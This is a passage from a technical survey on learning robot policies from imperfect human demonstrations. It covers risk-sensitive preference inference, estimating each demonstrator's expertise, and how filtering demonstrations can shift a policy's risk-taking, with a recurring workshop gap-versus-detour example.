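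The Ellsberg paradox from economics works the same way. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Most people offered 10 dollars for drawing red prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but a range of possible mixtures does.

To test the method, Singh and colleagues had ten people follow a car in a driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had to stay as close as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on as before, accelerated or slowed down, each with a 30 per cent chance, or changed lanes, with a 10 per cent chance. The participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not the odds. They practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

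Participants varied in how closely they followed. One stayed about six car lengths behind on average, and the risk-sensitive model predicted that person's following distance with 22 per cent less error than a risk-neutral model. For a participant who stayed about three car lengths behind, the error was only 2.6 per cent lower. The average reduction across all ten participants was 10.6 per cent. The risk-sensitive model helped most when the cars were close enough for sudden braking to be dangerous.

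For the most cautious participant, the two models inferred very similar goals, so the improvement came mainly from modelling risk. The inferred chance that the leading car would slow down ranged from about 50 to 85 per cent, well above the true 30. Caution alone may not explain this, because a merely risk-averse person who knew the odds would have a range that included the true figure. Either this participant also overestimated how often the car slowed down, or a minute of driving was too little to estimate the range accurately. Singh and colleagues found signs of slight overfitting in the same participant's results.

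The risk-neutral model used the true odds, which put it at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would be with a model of a risk-neutral driver who has false beliefs about the odds, with those beliefs also inferred from the recordings. If that model predicted just as well, the experiment would be evidence that drivers misjudge the odds, but little evidence of their attitudes to risk.

### Learning a utility function from behaviour

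Lazzati and Metelli describe risk attitude with a utility function in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. Their model of the demonstrator is

$$\pi^E\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big]$$

The reward $r$ represents the task, and the utility $U$ represents the person's attitude to risk. Because $U$ applies to the total reward, the best choice can depend on what the person has already earned. For the same reason, a policy needs a running total of the reward to match a person's return distribution.

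In their example, someone can take 50 euros or gamble on getting either 150 euros or nothing. Most people would presumably take the 50 if they had nothing, but might gamble if they already had 1,000 in their wallet. Suppose the gamble pays off half the time and utility is the square root of total wealth. With an empty wallet, the safe choice has an expected utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12. With 1,000 euros, the safe choice has 32.40 and the gamble 32.77. An observer who couldn't see the wallet might think this person was inconsistent, even though the utility function is the same in both cases.

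Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the reward and that the demonstrator knows the odds. For C, this rules out both the dislike of the gap and the false belief before the inference begins. They leave to future work the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility together.

Even so, many utilities usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose C's displeasure grows as some power of the delay. With a 5 per cent collision rate, C prefers the detour for any power above about 1.52, so the power could be 2 or 3. If the collision rate then fell to 1 per cent, C would start using the gap if the power were 2, but would keep taking the detour if it were 3. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utilities that fit the same behaviour can lead to different choices in this way whenever the odds or the rewards change. They also prove that a policy can be almost ideal under one utility and poor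 under another, even when both fit the same recordings.

Seeing the same person in different environments narrows the range. If C takes the detour at a 5 per cent collision rate and the gap at 1 per cent, the power must lie between about 1.5 and 2.6. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who knew the person's best choices for every possible set of odds and rewards could work out the utility exactly. No one could collect that much data, but the proof shows that variety helps in principle. It also helps with inferring rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward will carry over to new environments if the odds in the original ones differ in the right way, even if the reward isn't fully known.

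One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms searches for a utility that fits the demonstrator's behavior. It starts with a guess, calculates the best policy for that guess, and compares the policy's return distribution with the demonstrator's. It then raises the utility of returns that the demonstrator reached more often than the policy did, lowers the utility of those the demonstrator reached less often, and repeats. Another algorithm checks whether a proposed utility fits by calculating how far the demonstrator's choices fall short of the best possible under that utility.

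They tried both on answers from 15 members of their lab about an imaginary five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player could collect the level's normal pay, collect double but face a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The normal pay was 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level. The participants said what they would do at various levels, steps and running totals.

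Ten of the 15 participants sometimes chose differently depending on how much they had already won. This supports the model, but each question appeared only once, so some of these differences may have come from inconsistent answering.

Lazzati and Metelli also measured each person's utility separately, by asking what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as various certain sums. The table gives the percentage by which a person's choices in the game fell short of the best possible under each utility. A lower figure means a better fit:

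| Utility | Participant 4 | Participant 10 | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (square root) | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| Risk-neutral (linear) | 1% | 56% | 28% |
| Risk-seeking (square) | 1% | 88% | 45% |
| Measured separately for each person | 0% | 2% | 22% |

Cautious, neutral and bold attitudes fit Participant 4's answers almost equally well, so we can learn almost nothing from this game about that person's attitude to risk. Participant 10's own measured utility fits much better than the other utilities. But on average, using the same square-root curve for everyone fits better than using each person's measured utility. People may have found it too hard to plan well in the five-step game, or their attitude to risk may have differed between a single gamble and a series of choices. We can't use the shortfall to distinguish between these explanations, because a wrong utility and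 a planning mistake both increase it.

### Matching the learner's model to the teacher's

People may also treat rare events as more likely than they are, even when they know the odds. Cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk, includes this tendency and also gives losses more weight than gains. One common formula for the weight of a probability $p$ is

$$w(p)=\exp\big(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big)$$

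With $\gamma=0.61$, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 14 per cent. An operator who weighted collisions this way but was otherwise risk-neutral would see the gap as taking about 24 seconds and would take the detour. Such weighting could also explain C.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a learner has the wrong model of how its teacher chooses. In their simulation, a robot moved among pedestrians using seven basic actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Artificial teachers compared pairs of actions, each with a range of possible outcomes. Some judged the outcomes by expected utility and others by prospect theory.

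One learner assumed that the teacher followed expected utility. The other assumed prospect theory and estimated the teacher's risk attitude along with the reward. Each did better when its assumption matched the teacher. When the teacher followed prospect theory, the expected-utility learner's choices remained worse even with more data, probably because it had to explain the teacher's caution by distorting the reward. When the teacher followed expected utility, the prospect-theory learner learned less efficiently because of its extra parameters.

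The study involved no human teachers, and the researchers knew how each teacher chose, so they could tell which learner had the right model. An engineer working with human operators doesn't know in advance how they choose. A more flexible learner can separate caution from goals only if people's choices roughly follow the form the learner assumes.

### What would distinguish the explanations

An engineer who can change C's situation has more to go on than one who only has recordings. One test is to tell C the true collision rate. Another is to make collisions impossible and let C see that the gap is safe. A third is to offer C a choice between 1 dollar and a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the next operator to use the gap collides. The bet has to come before the engineer reveals the true rate. With the example's figures, the tests would turn out like this:

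| Why C takes the detour | After learning the true rate | If the gap is made safe | Dollar or ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by the worst 25 per cent of outcomes | Detour | Gap | Dollar |
| Believes the collision rate is 20 per cent | Gap | Gap | Ticket |
| Dislikes the gap as much as a 15-second delay | Detour | Detour | Dollar |
| Gives a 5 per cent chance the weight of 14 per cent | Detour | Gap | Ticket |

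No two rows are the same, so the three tests together can distinguish the four explanations. The results would be less clear for a real operator, who might be both cautious and mistaken, or might not believe the engineer's figures. Outside the example, operators' collision rates also differ, so low skill is another possible explanation, and an engineer would have to estimate skill separately.

The tests also rely on assumptions that they can't check: that C wants to save time, prefers more money to less, and has much the same attitude to a small bet as to a collision. Lazzati and Metelli's results give some reason to doubt the last assumption. A sufficiently perverse planner would fit any row of the table. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all ambiguity and modelling error will never be realistic, except perhaps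 in very narrow domains.

Waiting for C to learn from experience may not work either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that behaviour doesn't change over time. If an operator who often used the gap gradually stopped fearing it, that would suggest the fear came from a false belief. But C never enters the gap, so C never finds out how rarely doing so causes a collision.

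People may be least willing to face the situations that would reveal the most about their attitude to risk. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers designing more revealing situations, but warns that people may refuse to take part if the risks are too high.

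## Estimating each demonstrator's skill from the data

To find out whether C takes the detour out of caution or clumsiness, an engineer needs a separate estimate of C's skill. Grading every demonstration in a large dataset by hand would take too long, so several methods estimate skill from the recordings. They compare the demonstrators with one another, learning one policy for the whole group and a reliability score for each person at the same time. The data must identify who recorded each demonstration, but nobody has to rate the demonstrators' skill.

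### Skill as the opposite of randomness

Several later methods use ILEED as a comparison. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, treat every recorded action as a blend of the best policy and a random choice. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, demonstrator $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

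where $\pi^*$ is the unknown best policy and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's expertise level, between 0 and 1. With four actions, one of them clearly best, an operator with an expertise level of 0.8 picks the best action 85 per cent of the time: 80 per cent through skill and 5 per cent through luck.

The expertise level can depend on the situation:

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

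Here $f(s)$ is a list of numbers representing the skills the situation requires, $\omega_i$ is a list of numbers representing how good the demonstrator is at each skill, and $\sigma$ maps their product to the range from 0 to 1. The same operator can therefore score high when steering and low when grasping.

Training adjusts the policy and both lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator whose actions fit no pattern gets a low expertise level. The formula then gives their actions nearly the same probability whatever the best policy is, so their recordings have little influence on the policy ILEED learns. If everyone's level is 1, ILEED becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

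Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average and by up to 60 per cent. The gain was largest where the data best fitted the formula. In one simulated grid world with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators acted well and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of a maximum of about 1, and behaviour cloning scored 0.18.

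The gains with human operators were smaller. On robomimic's Square task, ILEED raised the success rate of history-dependent cloning by 7 to 8 points when the data came from one pair of similarly skilled operators. With two pairs the gain was 3 to 4 points, and with all six operators both methods succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts. If ILEED worked mainly by discounting the weaker operators, it should have helped most with all six, where skill varied most. It may instead have helped where data were scarce, or detected differences within the pairs. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

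ILEED can also rank people. Beliaev and colleagues divided online chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED the players' endgame moves but not their ratings. The estimated expertise levels rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

All these experiments used a single expertise level for each demonstrator, because letting it vary with the situation brought no improvement. Letting it vary did help in a simulation with three tasks in a row, where each of three demonstrators had mastered a different task and acted almost at random in the others. The best demonstrator earned 0.44 on average, and the learned policy earned 0.70. But when all three demonstrators were good at every task, the policy earned 0.89 and they earned 0.94.

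Low expertise can also look the same in the recordings as a best policy that varies its actions. Suppose the best policy in some situation is to go left three times in four, and everyone follows it perfectly. The recordings would look the same if the best policy were always to go left and everyone had an expertise level of 0.5. Beliaev and colleagues prove that overlap between the skills needed in different situations can rule out the wrong explanation, but their proof assumes that the method is given the skills each situation needs.

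### Consistent errors look like skill

An earlier method, *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), makes a similar assumption about continuous movements. It assumes that every demonstrator intends the best action but carries it out with random error, and that the typical size of the error differs from person to person. VILD estimates those sizes along with a reward function, and trains its policy by practice in simulation. When learning the reward, it draws more often on demonstrators with small errors. If one person's typical error is a third of another's, VILD uses that person's data nine times as often.

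With ten simulated demonstrators on a running robot, VILD scored 4,559, while the best of five other methods scored 1,244. VILD also ranked the demonstrators accurately by skill, but the experiment was designed so that their errors were random.

This kind of model can overestimate the skill of an operator with a steady bias. Suppose one operator always reaches about 3 millimetres to the left of a handle's middle, with a typical variation of 1 millimetre. Another operator's reaches are centred on the middle but typically vary by 3 millimetres. If both record equally often, the most probable single target is 2.8 millimetres to the left of the middle, because the biased operator's errors are more consistent and so look like skill.

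Pan and colleagues make the same objection to ILEED. A person may consistently struggle with one part of a task without acting at random, and a formula that contains only skill and randomness can't describe that.

### LEOS-IL: learning from who did what

In their own method, LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues replace the random choice with a second policy, which is worse than the best one but can be as regular as it likes. Each demonstrator's data are a mixture of the two, and the expertise level $\alpha_i$ is the share that comes from the best policy. The method works in six steps:

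1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to guess who produced each recorded action. The network gives each action an optimality score $f$ between 0 and 1, and a formula converts the score into a probability for each demonstrator.
3. Set each demonstrator's expertise level to the share of their actions that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat the two previous steps. If the levels end up almost equal, start again with new random ones.
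5. Ask an expert to check the labels of five actions. If most are wrong, swap "good" and "bad" throughout.
6. Let the policy practise in simulation, with more reward for actions that score higher, and keep refining the scores along the way.

With the setting that worked best in their tests, the formula in step 2 comes to

$$P(i\mid s,a)=\frac{\mu_i\,[\alpha_i f+(1-\alpha_i)(1-f)]}{\sum_j \mu_j\,[\alpha_j f+(1-\alpha_j)(1-f)]}$$

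where $\mu_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of the data. Take two operators with equal shares and expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that an action came from the better operator is then $0.1+0.8f$. If 70 per cent of such actions come from that operator, the score must be 0.75. Knowing who tends to do something therefore takes the place of knowing whether it is good.

The expert is needed because the data look the same if the two policies are swapped and every level $\alpha_i$ becomes $1-\alpha_i$. In tests on one robot, a single question worked about as well as five.

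During practice, the reward for an action is $-\log(1-f)$. The network also learns to score the policy's own early attempts as bad, while repeatedly relabeling the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of the recordings as good until the selection stabilizes.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated robots, with six demonstrators each time. In one test the expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other only from 0.05 to 0.15, so nine in ten actions were bad. The table gives average rewards. The last column shows GAIL trained only on the good actions, which requires labels the other methods don't have.

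| Robot | Expertise levels | Best other method without labels | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.9 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1 to 0.9 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
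| Swimmer | 0.05 to 0.15 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

In the wide range, the estimated expertise levels were off by less than 0.004 on average. In the narrow range, the estimates were too high but still in the right order. For the Ant robot, the method estimated the six demonstrators' expertise at between 0.15 and 0.25, and only 52 per cent of the actions it labelled good were actually good. Refinement during practice raised that share to 98 per cent.

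These are large improvements, but the tests used no human data. Every good action came from a fully trained policy and every bad one from an early version of the same policy. The six demonstrators differed only in their proportions of good and bad actions, as the method assumes, so the tests can't show what happens when people differ in other ways.

Pan and colleagues also helped LEOS-IL by setting $k$ to the true share of good actions, 50 or 10 per cent, which an engineer would rarely know. In the narrow test on the Ant robot, setting $k$ to 20 per cent cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757, while 5 per cent hardly changed it, so it is safer to guess low.

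ILEED did little better than plain behaviour cloning in these tests, and sometimes worse, but neither method involves practice in simulation. On Swimmer in the wide range, ILEED's best version scored 345, more than LEOS-IL, but its score fell to 17 with further training. Identifying the best version would have required the true reward. Some of ILEED's low scores may therefore be due more to unstable training than to its assumption about errors.

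### Operators A and C get different marks

All three methods assume that there is one best policy and that people differ only in how closely they follow it. In the workshop example, A and C are equally competent even though A always takes the gap and C never does.

Suppose an engineer applies ILEED's formula for separate actions to only the route choices in the 200 recorded trips. The most probable explanation is that the best policy always takes the gap, A has an expertise level of 1, and B and C have a level of zero, which means that they choose by flipping a coin. But C took the detour 40 times out of 40, which a coin would produce about once in a trillion tries. C still gets a zero because the formula can't describe someone who reliably does the opposite of the best policy.

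The resulting policy takes the gap every time, whereas the pooled policy took it on 65 per cent of trips. The engineer has removed caution while trying to remove incompetence. The skill estimates also depend on who recorded more trips. If C had recorded 101, the detour would count as the best policy and A would get the estimate of zero.

When each demonstrator has a single expertise level for all situations, taking the detour at the fork also lowers the weight of their recordings elsewhere. Suppose C faces ten equally common choices between two actions, agrees with the best policy in nine and takes the detour in the tenth. C's estimated level is 0.8, so C's recordings count for less in the other nine choices as well.

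ILEED's version for continuous steering produces a different result. Its best policy can have two peaks, one for each route, and a low expertise level only makes the peaks wider. If all three operators steer precisely, they all get levels close to 1. Caution doesn't lower anyone's level, but the policy again takes the gap on 65 per cent of trips.

LEOS-IL finds two explanations that fit the route choices equally well. Either the gap is good and A, B and C have expertise levels of 1, 0.5 and 0, or the detour is good and the levels are reversed. The expert's answers determine which one it adopts. If the questions are about the fork, a bold expert will mark C as incompetent and a cautious one will mark A.

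In a larger dataset, most of the questions would not involve the detour, and its score would depend on who takes it. Suppose A and C supply equal amounts of data, their other work puts their skill levels at 0.9 and 0.7, and only C takes the detour. In the formula, C's probability is highest when the detour's score is zero, so training pushes the score towards zero. The detour is rated as bad because the slightly less skilled operator prefers it.

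Tangkaratt and colleagues distinguish between demonstrators who differ in quality and those who are equally good but act differently, and they designed VILD for the first case. But an engineer who has only the recordings may not know which case applies.

### When most people share the habit

ILEED can treat a bad habit as the best policy if the habit is common. Suppose 99 drivers always roll through stop signs and one always stops. ILEED would estimate that rolling through is correct and that the careful driver acts at random.

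LEOS-IL depends less on how common a behaviour is. In the narrow test, only a tenth of the recorded actions came from the best policy, yet after refinement the method correctly labelled between 88 and almost 100 per cent of those actions as good, depending on the robot. But the method can learn only from differences between people. If every driver stops fully at the same low rate, a full stop doesn't help identify the driver, and the network has no basis for a score. The expert can't fix this in step 5, because the expert's answers only decide whether to swap all the labels at once.

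### Methods that allow several styles

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, drop the assumption of a single best policy. They name both levels of expertise and preferences for different strategies as reasons why demonstrators vary. Their method extends GAIL by giving the policy an extra input, a code $c$ that stays fixed during an attempt. Another network $Q$ tries to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and training increases

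$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid s,a)\big]$$

so that each code comes to stand for a recognisable way of acting. In a simple test, the recordings contained three kinds of roughly circular path without labels. GAIL learned something like an average of them, while InfoGAIL reproduced all three separately.

In the workshop, one code could come to mean the gap and another the detour, which would let the policy still reproduce C's caution. However, the designer has to fix the number of codes and how often each occurs. If two codes are equally common and the policy always takes the gap under one, it must also take the gap on 30 per cent of trips under the other to match the recorded 65 per cent.

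InfoGAIL doesn't rank the styles it finds. When Tangkaratt and colleagues ran it on demonstrators of mixed quality, it did well with particular codes but poorly on average when they drew codes at random. Someone has to choose a code, with no label to show whether it represents a preference or a lack of skill.

Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, argue that estimating expertise without any quality labels is "inherently ill-posed", because good demonstrators can behave very differently. Their method, L2D, starts from demonstrations that people have graded as good, okay or bad. It cuts them into short segments and learns to score each one, accounting for how far into the attempt it comes. It then uses the scores to pick the best of the ungraded demonstrations.

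On robomimic's Square task, policies trained on demonstrations selected by L2D succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts, the same rate as when demonstrations were selected by their true grades. Policies trained with ILEED succeeded in 54 per cent. In a harder test, where the graded and ungraded demonstrations came from different people, the success rate was 44 per cent with L2D's selection, 46 per cent with selection by the true grades and 20 per cent with random selection.

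This is good evidence that quality judgements can carry over to people with other styles. But half of the 300 demonstrations had grades, and the harder test had only three operators on each side, so L2D learned what a good operator looks like from one person. Kuhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between good and bad demonstrations is often unclear and depends partly on the demonstrator's style.

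L2D can accept both routes through the workshop if the grader does. If the grader marks detours down for being slow, L2D will learn to reject them from new operators too. The grader's attitude to risk then plays the same role as the expert's answers in LEOS-IL.

A different compromise is to keep a demonstrator's style only as far as the task allows. *ConsMimic*, the method in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025), adjusts the balance between style and task performance automatically during training. If a similar rule let the workshop robot's average time exceed the best possible by 20 per cent, the robot could average 18 seconds and take the detour on up to 60 per cent of trips. The method doesn't separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones, so it would keep a demonstrator's clumsiness as well as their caution.

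*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* presents a method that assumes all teachers mean to show the same policy, and looks for a simple policy close to what they did. With recordings from 20 people, it taught a robot arm to hit an air-hockey puck more often than three other methods did. But Sagheb and Losey expect it to learn only one route when people pass an obstacle on both sides, and only one task when people have different goals. For that case, they propose separating the demonstrations by what each person intended before correcting any errors.

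An engineer could group the demonstrations by route and compare operators only with others who took the same one. The engineer would compare A with B in the gap and B with C on the detour, so C would no longer be scored lower for avoiding the gap. But the engineer still couldn't tell how well C would drive in the gap, and an operator who avoided it because they were clumsy would end up in the same group as C.

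## Filtering demonstrations, and how filters can favour risk-takers

Engineers can also judge each recording separately, without estimating how skilled its operator is. They may discard attempts that failed, were slow or jerky, or seem to make the trained policy worse. Some recent methods instead repair poor recordings or immediately tell the operator how to improve the next one. Any of these steps can unintentionally change how much risk the policy takes.

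### What simple checks do to the workshop data

The simplest check throws out failures. In the workshop, 130 of the 200 recorded trips go through the gap, and at a 5 per cent collision rate six or seven of them end in a collision. Without those, about 124 gap trips and 70 detours remain. Another engineer might rank the trips by speed and keep only the fastest. The table shows how a policy that samples its actions would then behave, with the real collision rate still at 5 per cent:

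| Recordings kept | Gap trips | Detours | Gap time in the recordings | Policy takes the gap | Policy's average time | Policy's collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 130 | 70 | 15 s | 65% | 16.8 s | 3.3% |
| All without a collision | 124 | 70 | 10 s | 64% | 16.8 s | 3.2% |
| Fastest three-quarters | 124 | 26 | 10 s | 83% | 15.9 s | 4.1% |
| Fastest half | 100 | 0 | 10 s | 100% | 15.0 s | 5.0% |

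Removing the collisions hardly changes the route, but it removes all evidence that the gap is dangerous. The loss makes little difference to a cloned policy, which never uses the recorded times, but it matters to anyone who estimates outcomes from the same files. C's detours now seem to waste 10 seconds and avoid nothing, so an engineer trying to infer C's attitude to risk would probably conclude that C is mistaken or dislikes the gap.

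Keeping only the fastest recordings changes which route the policy learns. An owner who cares only about total time might welcome that, since the average falls from 16.8 to 15 seconds. But the speed filter would favour the gap even if the gap were slower on average. If 20 per cent of gap trips ended in a collision, the gap would average 30 seconds, but 104 of the 130 gap trips would finish in 10 seconds. The fastest 100 recordings would therefore all be collision-free gap trips, and a policy trained on them would average 30 seconds, compared with 26.5 for one trained on every recording.

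A failed attempt may also be sensible. An operator who stops at the entrance to the gap because the part is slipping has not delivered it, so a success check removes the recording. If the check removes all such recordings, the policy has no example of giving up when an attempt becomes dangerous.

Favouring smooth motion can also make successful demonstrations fail. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which people steer a simulated robot arm from a web browser. Its software rechecks that each attempt succeeded, cuts out stretches where nothing moves, smooths the motion and converts it to a fixed rate. This reduced average jerk by 80.8 per cent. But when the researchers replayed the processed recordings, the success rate fell from 100 per cent to 91.4 per cent after smoothing and 86.2 per cent after the rate conversion. Some of the abrupt corrections that smoothing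 removed had presumably been needed to complete the task.

### Predictability as a sign of quality

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score recordings without using any results. Their method, DemInf, estimates how much each recording contributes to the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

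$H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions, which measures how varied they are overall. $H(A\mid S)$ measures how varied they remain once the situation is known. A good dataset by this standard contains many different actions that are easy to predict from the situation.

DemInf first compresses the camera images and movements into short lists of numbers. It then estimates each step's contribution from how closely other recorded steps surround it, and averages these estimates to score the whole recording. Scoring whole recordings matters because a step-by-step filter might delete the moment of grasping an object, which is hard to predict even for skilled operators.

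On robomimic's can task, policies trained on the recordings DemInf kept did over 10 per cent better than policies trained on all of them. Hejna and colleagues also tested DemInf on a real robot arm, using datasets in which half of the demonstrations were deliberately poor. Training on the half DemInf rated best gave better policies than training on a random half. On the harder of the two tasks, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations did slightly better than training on DemInf's half. Hejna and colleagues warn that the method can favour demonstrations with long pauses, because standing still is very predictable, and that it assumes every demonstration succeeded.

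The score can also penalise the route that fewer operators take. Suppose the workshop robot turns left and right equally often over a whole trip. An action's exact contribution to the score is $\log_2\big(p(a\mid s)/p(a)\big)$, where $p(a)$ is how common the action is overall. At the fork, turning into the gap contributes $\log_2(0.65/0.5)=0.38$ bits, and turning towards the detour contributes $\log_2(0.35/0.5)=-0.51$ bits. If the recordings are otherwise alike, the filter removes the detours first, though it would remove the gap trips first if most operators were cautious.

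### Judging demonstrations by trial runs

People can't always tell which demonstrations a robot will be able to imitate. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, let the policy's own successes and failures decide. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the successful demonstrations.
2. Let several versions of it, saved at different points in training, attempt the task.
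3. For each version except the last, train a small network to predict from the robot's position whether an attempt will succeed.
4. Keep the network that best predicts the results of the last version.
5. Average its predictions over each demonstration, discard those that score below the average for the trial runs, and train a new policy on the rest.

In a simulated task like robomimic's Square, Chen and colleagues mixed a skilled person's recordings with those of scripted operators who gripped the nut differently. Across six mixtures, filtering raised average success from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. When the predictor was trained on only ten runs from each version, success was still 92.0 per cent. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, filtering raised success by an average of almost 30 percentage points. The method tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or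 held a pen by the edge of its cap. Those grips had worked for the operators but often failed when the robot copied them.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trace the results back to individual demonstrations. They use influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training it again. The estimated effect of demonstration $\xi$ on the policy's average result is

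$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a trial run of $H$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the policy would have been to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if the recorded step $(s,a)$ had counted more. A demonstration scores well if it encourages what the policy did in successful runs and badly if it encourages what the policy did in failed ones. The engineer removes the lowest scorers.

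Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with DemInf on robomimic. DemInf kept the demonstrations that people had graded highest, but the ones CUPID selected produced policies that were as good or better. How much filtering helped depended heavily on the task. About 15 per cent of the recordings were enough for lifting a cube, while on Square, removing almost any recording made the policy worse.

One of their real-robot experiments resembles the choice between the gap and the detour. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, by sliding it or by picking it up and repositioning it first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. For the tests, the researchers made sliding unreliable by redistributing the weight inside the bin, a change the robot couldn't see. The unfiltered policy always slid the bin and failed every time. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place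 demonstrations as lower quality, so the policy trained on its selection also kept sliding the bin. CUPID shifted the data towards picking up the bin, and success rose to between 84 and 88 per cent.

Filtering by trial runs can therefore make a policy safer or riskier, depending on what counts as success. Suppose the workshop engineer counts only collisions as failures, and collisions happen at the far end of the gap. An accurate predictor gives every position inside the gap a 95 per cent chance of success and every position on the detour 100 per cent. The average for the trial runs lies in between, so Demo-SCORE discards every gap recording and keeps every detour. If the engineer instead counts any trip over 15 seconds as a failure, Demo-SCORE discards every detour. In each case the filter keeps only one attitude to risk from the mixture, and it may not be the one most operators had.

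The number of trial runs also affects whether a filter can detect the danger. Agia and colleagues used 25 for each real-robot task. The unfiltered workshop policy has a 44 per cent chance of completing 25 runs without a collision ($0.9675^{25}$). In that case, Demo-SCORE would have no failures to learn from, and CUPID's scores would contain no information about the danger. With 100 runs, the chance of no collision falls to about 4 per cent.

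### Selecting for luck

Filtering by speed favours the gap because it keeps the lucky trips and drops the unlucky ones, even though the operators acted the same way in both. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses the same problem in the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict an action from the situation and the total reward that the attempt went on to earn. When a user asks for a high total, the network acts as people did in the attempts that reached it. Asking for a particular result therefore filters the demonstrations by result.

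In their example, a safe action always pays 1. A gamble also pays 1 half of the time, but it loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the recordings contain both equally often, a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 were lucky gambles. A network asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1=-0.17$$

although the safe action would have guaranteed the 1. More data does not help, because every losing gamble is missing from the attempts that the network imitates.

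The problem also appeared in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game with an element of chance. The Decision Transformer won at most 57 per cent of games, while Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, won 81 per cent with the same kind of network. ESPER groups attempts by what the player did, and training penalises any grouping that helps predict chance events. It then labels every attempt with the average result of its group, so a gamble gets the same label whether it succeeds or fails.

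In the workshop example, ESPER would label every gap trip 15 seconds if 5 per cent of them ended in a collision, or 30 seconds if 20 per cent did. At the higher rate, an engineer who selected trips by these labels would choose the detour, while one who selected by recorded speed would still choose the gap. This works only if the collisions are still in the data. If an ordinary success check had removed them, ESPER would label gap trips 10 seconds whatever the true collision rate. Its averages also leave out how much trip times vary, so they would still favour the gap at a 5 per cent collision rate.

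A later result seems to point the other way. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating the successful attempts can never lower the success rate. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the recordings, $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after taking action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the average chance of success in that situation. Actions that succeed more often than average become more common. If several people supplied the recordings, the situation $s$ may have to include the history of the attempt for this to hold.

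Filtering for success can improve results very little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the recordings contain both equally often. Imitating only the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, a hundredth of the possible gain. The workshop's success check helps slightly more, reducing collisions from 3.25 to 3.19 per cent.

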